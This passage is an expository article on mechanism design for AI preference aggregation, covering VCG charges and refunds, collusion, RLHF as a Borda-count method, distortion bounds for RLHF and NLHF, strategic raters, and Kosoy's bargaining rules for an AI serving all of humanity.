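*Strategy-proof Participatory Budgeting via a VCG-like Mechanism*, a later version of the work, gives an example with three residents and two services, where $\theta$ is the logarithm and $f$ is the square root. The last column below shows the results of applying the payment formula to this example.

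| | Tax | First service | Second service | Extra payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident 1 wants | 6.25 | 70% | 30% | 0.62 |
| Resident 2 wants | 2.36 | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |
| Resident 3 wants | 4.00 | 50% | 50% | 0.04 |
| Chosen budget | 3.75 | 40% | 60% | |

Wagner and Meir claim that honesty is strictly better than any lie, but the published proof has a gap. The proof converts the charge using the resident's true $\alpha_{if}$, whereas the mechanism has only the reported one, so someone who exaggerates how much they mind paying gets a smaller charge. If resident 1 asks for a tax of 4 instead of 6.25, their total payment falls from 4.37 to 3.69. The city's budget shrinks from 11.24 to 9.92, but resident 1 is better off under the utility function above. To make honesty exactly optimal, the city would have to learn $\alpha_{if}$ another way, perhaps from income records.

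The gap matters less in a large city. No one can gain more by lying than the VCG charge they would then face, and Wagner and Meir prove that these charges shrink like $1/n$. One report shifts the average preference, and so the budget, by about $1/n$. Close to the best budget, a shift of that size lowers each other resident's utility by only about $1/n^2$, or about $1/n$ in total. This assumes that people care about spending per head and that the best budget is unique and changes smoothly with the average preference. The city could replace the charges with a small tax discount for everyone, at a total cost that stays bounded as the population grows.

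### Giving the money back

In the holiday example, A pays 5 and B pays 3. The three travellers get 13 in total from the trip but keep only 5 of it, unless the AI can return the 8 they paid.

Suppose the AI splits the 8 equally. C then gets 2 from the holiday and a refund of 2.67. C can do better by reporting 2.9 for X and 8.9 for Z. Y still wins, with a total of 13 against 12.9 for both X and Z, but A now pays 5.9 and B pays 4.9, so C's refund rises to 3.60. To keep people honest, the AI must calculate each person's refund without using that person's report.

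With that restriction, no truthful rule that always picks the best outcome can return everything in every case. Green and Laffont's theorem leaves the designer only the terms $h_i$ to adjust. Take two people and a yes-or-no decision from which each either gains 1 or loses 1. If the payments always add up to zero, the best total welfare $W$ must equal $h_A(v_B) + h_B(v_A)$. The values of $W$ when both gain and when both lose must then have the same sum as its values in the two mixed cases, because both sums contain the same four $h$ terms. But the first sum is 2 + 0 and the second is 0 + 0. This impossibility is often attributed to Green and Laffont, though Cavallo (2006), in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, credits it to Leonid Hurwicz in 1975.

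Cavallo returns as much as is safe. The AI asks what the smallest total VCG revenue could have been, given everyone's reports except $i$'s, and pays $i$ a share $1/n$ of it. Person $i$ can't influence this refund, and the refunds never add up to more than the AI actually collects. If four people want one item and value it at 10, 8, 5 and 4, the winner pays 8. The first two people each get back 5/4 and the others 8/4, which returns 6.5 of the 8, or 81%. The AI keeps

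$$\frac{2}{n}\,(\text{second-highest value} - \text{third-highest value}),$$

which approaches zero as the group grows. When each outcome benefits only one person, no other rule ever leaves more money with the participants, provided that it is truthful, picks the best outcome, needs no outside money, leaves nobody worse off for taking part and treats people alike.

The method can fail completely when a decision affects everybody, as a shared AI's decisions usually do. In the holiday example, every refund is zero. Whatever B and C report, A could have claimed an enormous value for the holiday they jointly like best. Then nobody would have changed the outcome, so the AI would have collected nothing. The same reasoning applies to B and C, and to any group whose members may have any values.

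Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues, in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems*, study a community that can build a bridge or keep the money. Suppose ten people have £100, which they will split equally if they don't build. One of them values the bridge at just over £100 and the others don't want it. VCG builds it and charges that person £90, so nine-tenths of the value leaves the group. Cavallo's refund is always zero here too, but other refunds help. For three people, Naroditskiy and colleagues found one that guarantees the group two-thirds of the value, the best possible guarantee, compared with a third under VCG. Their calculations suggest that large groups might keep nearly everything, but they tested an actual rule, which beats VCG, only for groups of four to six.

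The AI can also give up some accuracy to keep the money within the group. Cavallo describes a 2004 proposal by Boi Faltings to run VCG among some of the people and give the revenue to the rest. Suppose the AI leaves out one traveller at random, before anyone reports. Without C, it books Y and B pays 4 to C. Without A, it books Z and C pays 1 to A. Without B, it books X and A pays 7 to B. The holidays are worth 13, 12 and 11 to the group, an average of 12, and the travellers keep all the money. Under ordinary VCG, they are left with 5 after payments. In a large population, the AI can run VCG among a random sample and divide the revenue among everyone else.

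### Collusion and false accounts

Two people who lie together can escape VCG's charges, much as A did with her two accounts in the language-model example. Suppose B and C each add 20 to their reports for Z, so the totals become 11 for X, 13 for Y and 52 for Z. B pays nothing, because C's lie is enough for Z to win by 28 to 11 without B's report. C pays nothing either, because B's lie is enough for Z to win by 24 to 11 without C's.

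The last column of the table shows C carrying out the attack alone with two accounts. Through each account, C reports that Z is worth 8 and the other holidays are worth nothing. If either account were removed, Z would still win by 12 to 11, so neither pays.

| Final utility | Honest | B and C collude | C uses two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Money collected | 8 | 0 | 0 |

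With one account, C would have had to pay 7 for Z. A cap on reported values doesn't help, because C doesn't report more than Z's true value to C on either account.

The colluders also have no reason to betray each other. If C goes back to an honest report, Z still wins and C still pays nothing, although B now has to pay 3. Wagner and Meir point out that collusion is less stable under a mechanism in which honesty is strictly better than every lie, because each member would then gain by breaking the agreement. Decisions that respond to every small change in a report, such as setting a tax rate, have this advantage over a choice among three holidays. But the advantage depends on the members being unable to bind one another, and it doesn't help against false accounts, because one person controls all of them.

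The attack is risky if others try it too. Suppose C's two accounts each claim 20 for Z, and A opens two accounts that each claim 20 for X. Z wins by 44 to 40, and each of C's accounts pays 16, so C pays 32 in total for a holiday worth 8. An attacker who knows roughly what the others will report can avoid this loss, so the risk is a weak deterrent in a small group that decides often.

### Paying without money

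An AI could give every user 100 points a month and run VCG in points. Wealth has no influence if people can't sell their points. The surplus does no harm, because the AI can cancel the points it collects without making the holidays any worse. But points are valuable only for influencing later decisions. Unused points are worthless on the last day of the month, so A would happily bid all of hers on X, and the charge would no longer discourage exaggeration. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* lists points schemes among the cases where utility isn't quasilinear. If points never expire and each decision uses only a few, their value stays nearly constant and honesty is nearly optimal. Points also make fake accounts more attractive, since each one gets its own allowance.

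Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many similar decisions can replace payments. Suppose A and B share a living room and always disagree about the music. Each cares strongly on half the evenings, when getting their way is worth 3, and mildly on the others, when it is worth 1. If the AI asks them each evening how much they care, both always claim to care strongly, so the AI tosses a coin and their combined value averages 2 per evening. If the AI instead lets each of them claim to care strongly on exactly 50 of the next 100 evenings, they do best by saving those claims for the evenings when they do care strongly, and the average rises to nearly 2.5.

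The quota won't match anyone's wishes exactly. On average A has to misstate her feelings on about 4 evenings out of 100, but only about 40 out of 10,000, so the share of evenings on which she must do this falls as the number of decisions grows. VCG's guarantees therefore hold only approximately, with people nearly honest in equilibrium and the result nearly efficient. The AI must know in advance how often people care strongly, and their feelings must be independent from one evening to the next and between people. The quota also normalises people's utilities by giving everyone the same number of strong claims, so the AI will treat A and B alike even if A cares strongly on 90 evenings and B on 10. The method can't help with a decision that comes only once, such as how to set up the AI itself.

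Users could instead give up time or effort, for example by waiting in a queue before their report counts. Unlike the discomfort of a misleading demonstration, this burden falls on honest people too, and nobody receives what they give up. If the travellers gave up their 8 units in wasted time, they would keep 5, less than the average of 12 they would get from a holiday chosen at random. Larger groups waste less per person, but the waste can still be serious. Among the million evenly divided people in the earlier example, VCG charges average 2p each, or about £20,000 in total. Choosing the better option instead of tossing a coin is worth about £40,000 to them, so wasting time equal in value to the charges would use up half the gain. VCG's proof still applies if each extra minute is an equal burden to the same person. But an hour is a greater burden to a busy parent than to someone with nothing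 else to do, so people with spare time get more weight.

Wagner and Meir suggest currencies that somebody can use, such as hours of community work, storage space or computing power. For an AI, the closest equivalent is a share of its own future services. Each user might start the year with 100 hours of the AI's time and lose a few minutes whenever their report changes a decision at others' expense. The AI can collect these minutes without a bank and give rich and poor users the same allowance. But an extra hour is usually worth less to someone who already has many. If $h$ hours are worth $10\sqrt{h}$ to someone, an extra hour is worth about 0.5 when they have 100 and 1.6 when they have 10. Small deductions from a large allowance barely change the value of an hour, so they preserve nearly all of VCG's guarantee, while large ones bring back A's problem with her 20 units of money. Losing hours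 also won't deter a user who plans to leave the service, and will hardly deter one who rarely uses it. The AI must also decide who gets the hours it collects, and if it shares them among the people whose reports set the charges, they have the same reason to lie as C had when the AI split the 8.

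## Learning from human feedback without payments

An AI that charges its users no hours or money has none to refund. In ordinary RLHF, the developer pools all the raters' comparisons anonymously and fits one reward model to them. Raters pay nothing for influence and never report how strongly they hold their preferences.

### What pooling does to honest answers

The usual reward model treats all the comparisons as coming from one slightly inconsistent person. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(r(x) - r(y))$, where $r$ is the fitted reward and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The raters are actually many people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted rewards then rank the options by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged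 over the other options.

The proof is short if raters compare every pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards make each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

$$\sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y} p(x \succ y),$$

where $p(x \succ y)$ is the share of answers that favour $x$ over $y$, and counts as one half when $x$ and $y$ are the same option. The left side rises with $r(x)$, so an option with more wins must have a higher reward.

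Suppose A, B and C compare the three holidays and always choose the one they value more.

| | Share preferring it to X | To Y | To Z | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Y | 2/3 | – | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Z | 2/3 | 1/3 | – | 1/2 |

Y wins, and with a total of 13 it is also the best holiday for the group. But suppose X is worth 16 to A instead of 10. X's total rises to 17, but A already chose X in every comparison, so no answer changes. The AI still books Y, which leaves the group 4 units worse off than X would.

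The Borda count is in effect another way of rescaling utilities, which replaces each person's value for an option with the share of the other options they like less. A's 10, 6 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and so would 16, 6 and 0. Like the 0-to-1 scale, this one depends on which other options are on the list. If the developer adds two slightly worse versions of Z, with later flights, and everyone ranks them just below Z, then C puts three holidays above Y. Z now overtakes Y by 9 wins to 8, although neither new option is anyone's first choice.

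Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that pooling ranks options by average utility when disagreement follows the same random pattern for every option. Pooling can fail to produce that ranking when one group has an unusual stake in one option. Their example is a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms a few badly.

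### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a user with utilities $u$ prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x) - u(y)))$. The number $\beta$ is the same for everyone, and a higher $\beta$ means that people more consistently choose the option with higher utility. They define the distortion of a training method as a ratio, taken for the population of users that makes it largest. The ratio is the average utility of the best model the developer could have trained, divided by the average utility of the model that the method produces from unlimited comparisons.

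Suppose 20% of students value an answer about the grant at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80% value the grant answer at 0 and each of many other answers at 0.1. With $\beta = 5$, the first group chooses the grant answer over any other 99% of the time and the second group does so 38% of the time. The grant answer therefore wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. Its average value is 0.20 and that of each other answer is 0.08, but nobody can tell from the pooled comparisons alone which answer is the valuable one.

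This happens because $\sigma$ flattens as preferences get stronger. A preference of 0.1 moves the probability of a student's choice 12 percentage points from an even split, but a preference ten times as strong moves it only 49 points. If the probability rose linearly with utility, counting wins would give average utility exactly.

When each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

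$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}.$$

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this bound. It replaces the reward model with a game in which two models each give an answer, and the model whose answer raters would prefer wins. The method looks for an equilibrium, a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats more than half the time.

That includes the mixture with the highest average utility, which is why the method works. Let $W^*$ be that mixture's average utility and $W$ the equilibrium's. Let $L$ be the slope of $\sigma$ at zero and $\ell$ its average slope between 0 and $\beta$. Straight lines with these slopes bound the curve, so the equilibrium's win rate against the best mixture is at most $\frac{1}{2} + \beta(LW - \ell W^*)$. That win rate is also at least one half, so $W^*/W$ can't exceed $L/\ell$, which equals the bound above. The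 proof for RLHF has to use these lines twice because RLHF compares options through their average opponent, so its upper bound is $(L/\ell)^2$.

| $\beta$ | How often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of NLHF | Upper bound for RLHF, with no limit on drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

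For large $\beta$, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$, twice that of NLHF. Both distortions grow as raters become more consistent, because a rater who always picks the better answer doesn't show how much better it is.

When the developer limits how far training may move the model from the base model, NLHF keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and there are three answers, P, Q and R. Nearly all users value R at 1, P at 0.1 and Q at 0, but one in 5,000 values Q at 1 and P and R at 0. Raters nearly always compare P and Q with R and almost never with each other. Because of the few users who value Q, it beats R slightly more often than P does, so it gets a higher reward than P. This does no harm if the model can answer R. But if the base model almost never gives R and the limit on training keeps it rare, training has to choose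 between P and Q. RLHF chooses Q, whose average value to users is 1/500 of P's.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. For both methods, the exponential result requires raters to compare answers very unlike those the base model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues do not establish how high RLHF's distortion can be when the base model supplies the answers.

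These are worst cases, and ordinary disagreements may be much milder. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured welfare with held-out ratings. In the group that did worst, NLHF's average distortion was 1.28. Their method, which can serve different groups differently, reduced this to 1.08. Such a method could show the grant answer to the students who need it, but it can't help three people who have to take the same holiday. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) keeps a single model and recovers the population's average utility from comparisons, under additional assumptions about how preferences vary.

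Another remedy is to collect many comparisons from each person and estimate each person's utilities separately, as Landolt and colleagues do. But without payments, A can then exaggerate her utilities.

### What one dishonest rater can do

C can exploit the Borda count with one false answer, by claiming to prefer X to Y. X and Y then each win half of their comparisons, as Z already does, so all three tie. If the AI breaks the tie at random, C's expected value rises from 2 to 3.67, while the group's expected total falls from 13 to 12.

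This lie works because training searches for the option with the highest reward. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that instead chooses at random between two options, with probabilities predicted from the fitted rewards. If each pair of holidays comes up equally often, the model picks X, Y and Z in the ratio 2 to 4 to 3, and C expects 3.78. The false answer would only move probability from Y to X, lowering C's expectation to 3.67.

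Pooled training is provably truthful in this setting if raters always give the same answer to the same question, their utilities are linear in the model's features, and the training questions match those the model later faces. The model then behaves as if it let a randomly chosen rater settle each question. This can still sacrifice a minority with strong preferences to a majority with weak ones, and the welfare loss has no upper limit when people can end up worse off than under a coin toss. When Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rule to preferences estimated from 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers, it lost only part of the achievable welfare but left some people worse off than a coin toss would have.

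*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* explains that raters who give noisy answers can misreport the strength of a preference as well as its direction, whereas consistent raters can misreport only the direction. For example, someone who slightly prefers one answer can choose it every time and appear to have a strong preference.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* examines a system that estimates each rater's reward function separately and adds them together. A rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the answer. Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about humour. One answer scores 0.5 on both features, and a second scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for humour. If both raters report honestly, the first answer wins by 1 to 0.75. But the rater who likes detail can also pretend to dislike humour as much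 as the other rater likes it. The first answer's total then falls to 0.5, so the second wins. The liar's reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

One rater who lies can destroy almost all of the welfare. Suppose nine raters each gain 1 from answer P and nothing from answer Q, while a tenth gains 0.01 from Q and nothing from P. Q is much longer than P, but none of the raters care about length. If the tenth rater pretends to love long answers and the system accepts a claimed value of 10, Q wins by 10 to 9, and total welfare falls from 9 to 0.01. The paper's construction also requires the honest raters' preferences to be so mild that one rater claiming the permitted maximum outweighs all of them together.

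### The price of honesty without charges

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests replacing Borda-like averaging with rules that are harder to manipulate, such as picking any option that beats every other head to head. This may reduce manipulation, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem rules out a complete solution for unrestricted preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the theorem and its extension to lotteries to derive the earlier limit that a truthful method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare.

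Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all value the same compromise at 0.9. The compromise is worth 9 in total, and each favourite is worth 1. A truthful method must follow a single rater, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick a rule of either kind at random. If there are many possible compromises, the designer can't know which one to include in a fixed pair, so the method gets a total of about 1 instead of 9.

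VCG chooses the compromise, which has a total utility of 9. If any rater left, the other nine would still want the compromise, so nobody pays anything. A rater who exaggerated enough to win their favourite would pay 8.1 for an improvement of 0.1, and the threat of that payment is enough to keep everyone's reports honest.

The gap is often much smaller. Following a randomly chosen rater gives each person a $1/k$ chance of getting their favourite. If nobody values any option below zero, this achieves at least $1/k$ of the best total on average. In the holiday example it averages 12, more than the 5 that VCG leaves the travellers if nobody returns their payments. VCG would also give little weight to students who need a grant, because they can't pay much.

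### Taking the median

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gets around the $1/k$ limit by restricting what raters can want and what the AI can do. Its algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum-likelihood estimates), has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weight on every feature from that rater's comparisons alone, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters, allowing for every combination of weights within the margins.
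3. Choose the behaviour whose value is highest when those medians turn out as unfavourably as the margins permit.

A median is less sensitive to exaggeration than a mean. If five raters' weights on humour are −3, −1, 1, 2 and 5, the median is 1 and the mean is 0.8. If the rater who likes humour most claims 50 instead of 5, the mean rises to 9.8 but the median stays at 1. That rater could change the median only by claiming a weight below 1, which would make the AI less humorous than they want.

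This reasoning holds only if the AI can adjust each feature within fixed limits without affecting the others. The best behaviour is then to push every feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight. With perfect estimates, the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. The condition fails in the example of detail and humour, because the AI could get more detail only by giving up humour.

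With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

$$\kappa \sqrt{d/n}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the things the AI might do. It has to cover all possible behaviour, because a lie might lead the AI far from the behaviour that is best for the group. The paper also bounds the welfare lost, by roughly

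$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

with a coverage factor on the second term that depends only on the best behaviour. The second term is demanding. Ignoring constants and coverage, with 10 features and 100 raters it falls below 1 only after each rater has made 100,000 comparisons.

The proof of the welfare bound also has a gap. It assumes that the median and mean of the raters' weights are nearly equal in a large group, which is true if the weights are spread symmetrically but not in general. Suppose 80% of students put a weight of −1 on mentioning the Pell Grant and 20% put a weight of 10 on it. The mean is 1.2, so mentioning the grant raises welfare, but the median is −1 however many students take part. The limit on gains from lying doesn't depend on this assumption, so the method can keep raters honest and still ignore a minority with a strong need, much as the Borda count does.

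### Paying raters for effort

Hired raters who will never use the model can save time by answering carelessly. A VCG charge doesn't discourage this, but a payment for good work can. Suppose a rater values the effort of reading two answers properly at 5p, and careful raters find the better answer 80% of the time. The developer pays each rater a bonus whenever two raters agree. Two careful raters agree 68% of the time, while a careful rater and a guesser agree 50% of the time, so effort is worthwhile if the bonus is more than about 28p. However, raters who always choose the first answer on the screen agree every time without doing any work.

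In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model raters who choose how hard to work and whether to report honestly. They set out three properties that a payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed equilibria, honest reporting and effort. They hope to prove that their framework, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can have all three.

A bonus for good work depends on what a report shows about the rater's effort and honesty, while a VCG charge depends on how the report affects everyone else. A 28p bonus has very little effect on a user who stands to gain £100 from a biased model, but a VCG charge grows with the harm the user causes.

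Simple bonuses for agreement, like schemes that give more weight to the most accurate rater, treat conflicts between raters' interests as disagreements about fact. A low-income student who prefers the answer about grants would earn more by choosing the answer they expect richer students to choose, so the developer would be paying the minority to hide its preferences.

### Pooling and strategic rating in practice

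Wojtowicz and colleagues still describe pooled RLHF as the standard way to align frontier models in 2026. In HH-RLHF, a data set published by Anthropic, some raters chose the more helpful and honest of two answers, while others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on the pooled data. They tested the models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on the pooled data in 25%.

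They also trained a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement among raters shows up as a wide range. Judging answers by the low end of the range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. A developer can do this without knowing which instructions each rater followed. But this cautious rule would also penalize an answer that a few people badly need and most people dislike.

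Wojtowicz and colleagues say that deliberate misreporting isn't a major issue for today's chatbots, though they offer no data. They expect it to matter more as AI systems make decisions with higher stakes for the people affected. That seems plausible, since a contractor comparing two poems gains little from lying, while a patient whose answers help set the rules for allocating kidneys could gain a lot.

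Careless or unstable answers already measurably affect human feedback data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF data sets and found that removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It also shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. However, this filter would not stop strategic raters, because someone who always gives the same false answer looks perfectly consistent. It might also remove an honest person who finds the choice difficult.

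## Bargaining among all users without payments

A rater who lies can make one chatbot slightly worse for everyone else. People would have far stronger reasons to lie to an AI that shaped everybody's future, and charging them might not work because their money might be worthless. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, has sketched several ways for such an AI to serve everyone alive when it is launched. The AI works out a bargain, without payments, that leaves everybody at least as well off as some fallback, rather than maximising the sum of their utilities.

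### Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky

A bargaining rule starts from the outcomes that the AI could bring about, including lotteries among them, and a disagreement point, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. Write $d_i$ for person $i$'s utility at the disagreement point. Among the outcomes that give everyone at least $d_i$, the Nash rule picks the one with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \big(v_i(x) - d_i\big).$$

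The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule compares each person's gain with the most they could have gained. If $m_i$ is the highest utility that $i$ can get without pushing anyone else below the disagreement point, the rule makes the fraction

$$\frac{v_i(x) - d_i}{m_i - d_i}$$

equal for everyone and as large as possible. In larger groups, where exact equality can waste gains, the AI can maximise the smallest fraction instead.

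Neither rule needs a common unit. If A doubles all her numbers, every product doubles, so the same outcome still has the highest product. The doubling cancels in the Kalai-Smorodinsky fraction. Adding a constant to all her numbers raises $d_A$ by the same amount, so it doesn't change the result under either rule.

Suppose the three travellers stay at home if they can't agree, and each values staying at home at 0. The table shows the lottery each rule picks and each person's expected utility from it.

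| Rule | X | Y | Z | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0% | 71% | 29% | 4.3 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 40% | 18% | 42% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

Doubling A's numbers changed the holiday with the highest total value from Y to X, but it doesn't change these percentages. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, everyone gets 51% of the value of their favourite holiday. The rule makes little use of Y, the best compromise by total value, because Y gives B the full value of B's favourite holiday but gives C only a quarter of the value of C's.

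The Nash rule also handles D, the traveller who values every holiday at about 5 and whose tiny preference for X decided the result on the 0-to-1 scale. It measures D's gains relative to staying at home, so D's factor in the product is about 5 whichever holiday is chosen, and the lottery stays the same.

Ignoring units also has a drawback, which *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* illustrates with 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each for $10 million. Both rules give them 50 tokens each, so Alice gets 50 cents and Bob gets $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, both rules give him all the tokens and leave each of them with $500 million. VCG would also give Bob all the tokens. In general, if people value some resource linearly and have enough of it to pay for any change, both rules maximise the total surplus and split it equally. Without payments,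 the AI cannot tell whether Bob benefits more from a token or just uses bigger numbers.

### Choosing the disagreement point

The choice of fallback can affect the outcome more than the choice of rule. If the travellers will go to X unless they agree on something else, both rules pick X, because it is A's favourite and any change would make her worse off. If the fallback is Z, C's favourite, both rules pick Z for the same reason.

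Kosoy rejects two obvious fallbacks for a bargain among all of humanity. One is the utility each person can guarantee themselves whatever the others do. For Alice, that means a world in which everyone else tries to make her life as bad as possible. A commenter liked this fallback because almost any agreement would improve on it. Kosoy replied that this fallback could be far worse for a person than not existing.

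The other is a world without people. If one person would rather nobody existed, any other outcome makes that person worse off, so the AI has to leave the world empty.

A third possibility is to let a randomly chosen person decide. The travellers' expected utilities would then be 5.3, 3.0 and 3.7. No lottery among the three holidays would make one traveller better off without making another worse off, so they would have nothing left to bargain over.

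### A fallback built from smaller groups

Kosoy's own proposal defines the fallback by asking what the AI would do for slightly smaller groups. For one person, the AI simply does what is best for that person. For a larger group $P$, write $x^*(P \setminus j)$ for the outcome it would choose if person $j$ didn't exist. Person $i$'s disagreement utility is

$$d_i = \min_{j \in P} v_i\big(x^*(P \setminus j)\big),$$

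and the AI then applies the Nash rule. If a smaller group has several best outcomes, the AI uses the one that is worst for $i$. Usually $i$ does worst in the world where the AI doesn't consider $i$ at all. Kosoy nevertheless takes the minimum over everyone, which ensures that the AI can always reach the disagreement point. The outcome for any one of the smaller groups gives each person at least their minimum.

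Kosoy's rule and VCG's pivot term both consider the group without one person, but Kosoy's rule uses how well that person would have fared, while the pivot term uses what the others would have had. In the holiday example, suppose the AI still takes along a traveller whose wishes it ignores. Without A's wishes, it would toss a coin between Y and Z, which is worth 3 to A on average. Without B's, it would toss a coin between X and Z, worth 2 to B, and without C's, it would toss a coin between X and Y, worth 1.5 to C. Bargaining from these values gives Y a probability of 81% and Z 19%.

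Now suppose there is one selfish person, who gets 1 from existing and 0 otherwise, and one misanthrope, whose utility is minus the number of people who exist. If the misanthrope chose alone, the world would be empty, so the selfish person's fallback is 0. If the selfish person chose alone, they would exist, so the misanthrope's fallback is −1. If the selfish person exists with probability $p$, they gain $p$ over their fallback and the misanthrope gains $1 - p$. The product of these gains, $p(1-p)$, is highest at $p = 1/2$.

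With $n$ selfish people, each still has a fallback of 0 and the misanthrope's is $-n$. The AI maximises

$$p^n \cdot n(1 - p), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

On average, slightly less than one person is missing, regardless of the group's size. Among eight billion people, each would face a risk of about one in eight billion of being missing.

Kosoy presents this as evidence that the rule resists outliers, but the protection weakens quickly when several people share the same wish. Working her definition through with $m$ misanthropes gives

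$$p = \frac{n}{n+1} \cdot \frac{n}{n+2} \cdots \frac{n}{n+m}.$$

With eight billion selfish people, 10,000 misanthropes lower each person's chance of existing to 99.4%, 100,000 lower it to 54%, and 300,000 lower it to 0.4%. The recursion removes only one person at a time, so each misanthrope's fallback includes everything the others would have won. If the fallback left out all 300,000 at once, the chance would be 99.996%.

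The result also depends on whether people care about one another. If each of the $n$ people values the number of them who exist, Kosoy gives the expected number as

$$n\left(1 - \frac{1}{(n+1)!}\right).$$

The formula gives 1.67 for two people, but her definition gives 1.5. The formula fits a variation she suggested later, in which the AI ignores $j$'s wishes instead of considering a world without $j$.

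Kosoy offered the variation because the original definition requires the AI to evaluate worlds in which some of its users don't exist. A commenter was uneasy about a rule that allows making people disappear. Kosoy answered that people would disappear only if enough people wanted it strongly enough, and that it might be better to give less weight to wishes about how others should live. Under the variation, however, a widely hated person's fallback could be worse than death. She thinks that in both versions people gain nothing by making threats, because the fallback doesn't depend on what people could do to each other.

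The bargain is also hard to compute, because the recursion needs an outcome for every possible subgroup. For 30 users, that means over a billion bargains. VCG needs only one optimisation for the group and one more for each person.

### Wishes about other people's lives

In another discussion, from 2021, Kosoy used a simpler fallback in which everyone dies. She considered this natural because she expected that outcome if nobody built an aligned AI. The bargain then leaves each user at least as well off as if they were dead. The users are the people alive when the AI is launched, because it can identify only them and its developers need only their support. The users' utility functions include any wish they have for future people to be treated well.

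Kosoy expects most people to care little about what happens far from them, so the AI could give each person a private utopia. No one's utopia could include a simulation of an existing person without that person's consent. She worried that the Nash rule might give a worse outcome than this to infamous people whom millions want to harm. Cederborg has the same concern about the sum. Suppose a million people each have a life worth 1, plus up to 0.001 more from seeing one woman suffer. Her life is worth 1 if they leave her alone and 0, the same as death, if she suffers as much as possible. The Nash rule leaves her with about 0.001, while Kalai-Smorodinsky leaves her with 0.999. Kosoy preferred Kalai-Smorodinsky for this reason, but noted that huge differences in how much people could gain might cause problems for it.

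Neither rule helps if one user thinks everyone's death is the best outcome. Kosoy suggested filtering out such outliers. A commenter replied that some living people would almost certainly hold this view, and asked what principle should be used to choose whom to remove. Intelligence wouldn't be a good criterion, since people often conclude through reasoning that it would be better if nobody existed.

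Kosoy then proposed changing how the AI reads people's utilities. Her "denosing" operator takes its name from nosy preferences, which are wishes about how other people live. *Aggregation* teaches the subject together with Sen's proof about personal rights. Let $x_i$ be everything that user $i$ experiences, $x_{-i}$ everything the other users experience, and $y$ whatever else people care about but nobody observes. The operator replaces $u_i$ with

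$$(D_i u_i)(x_i, x_{-i}, y) = \max_{x'} u_i(x_i, x', y).$$

It scores each outcome as if the others were having exactly the experiences that $i$ would like them to have. The AI then bargains in two stages:

1. It bargains over the denosed utilities, with everyone's death as the disagreement point.
2. It works out what each person's original utility would be under that agreement, and bargains again from there with the original utilities.

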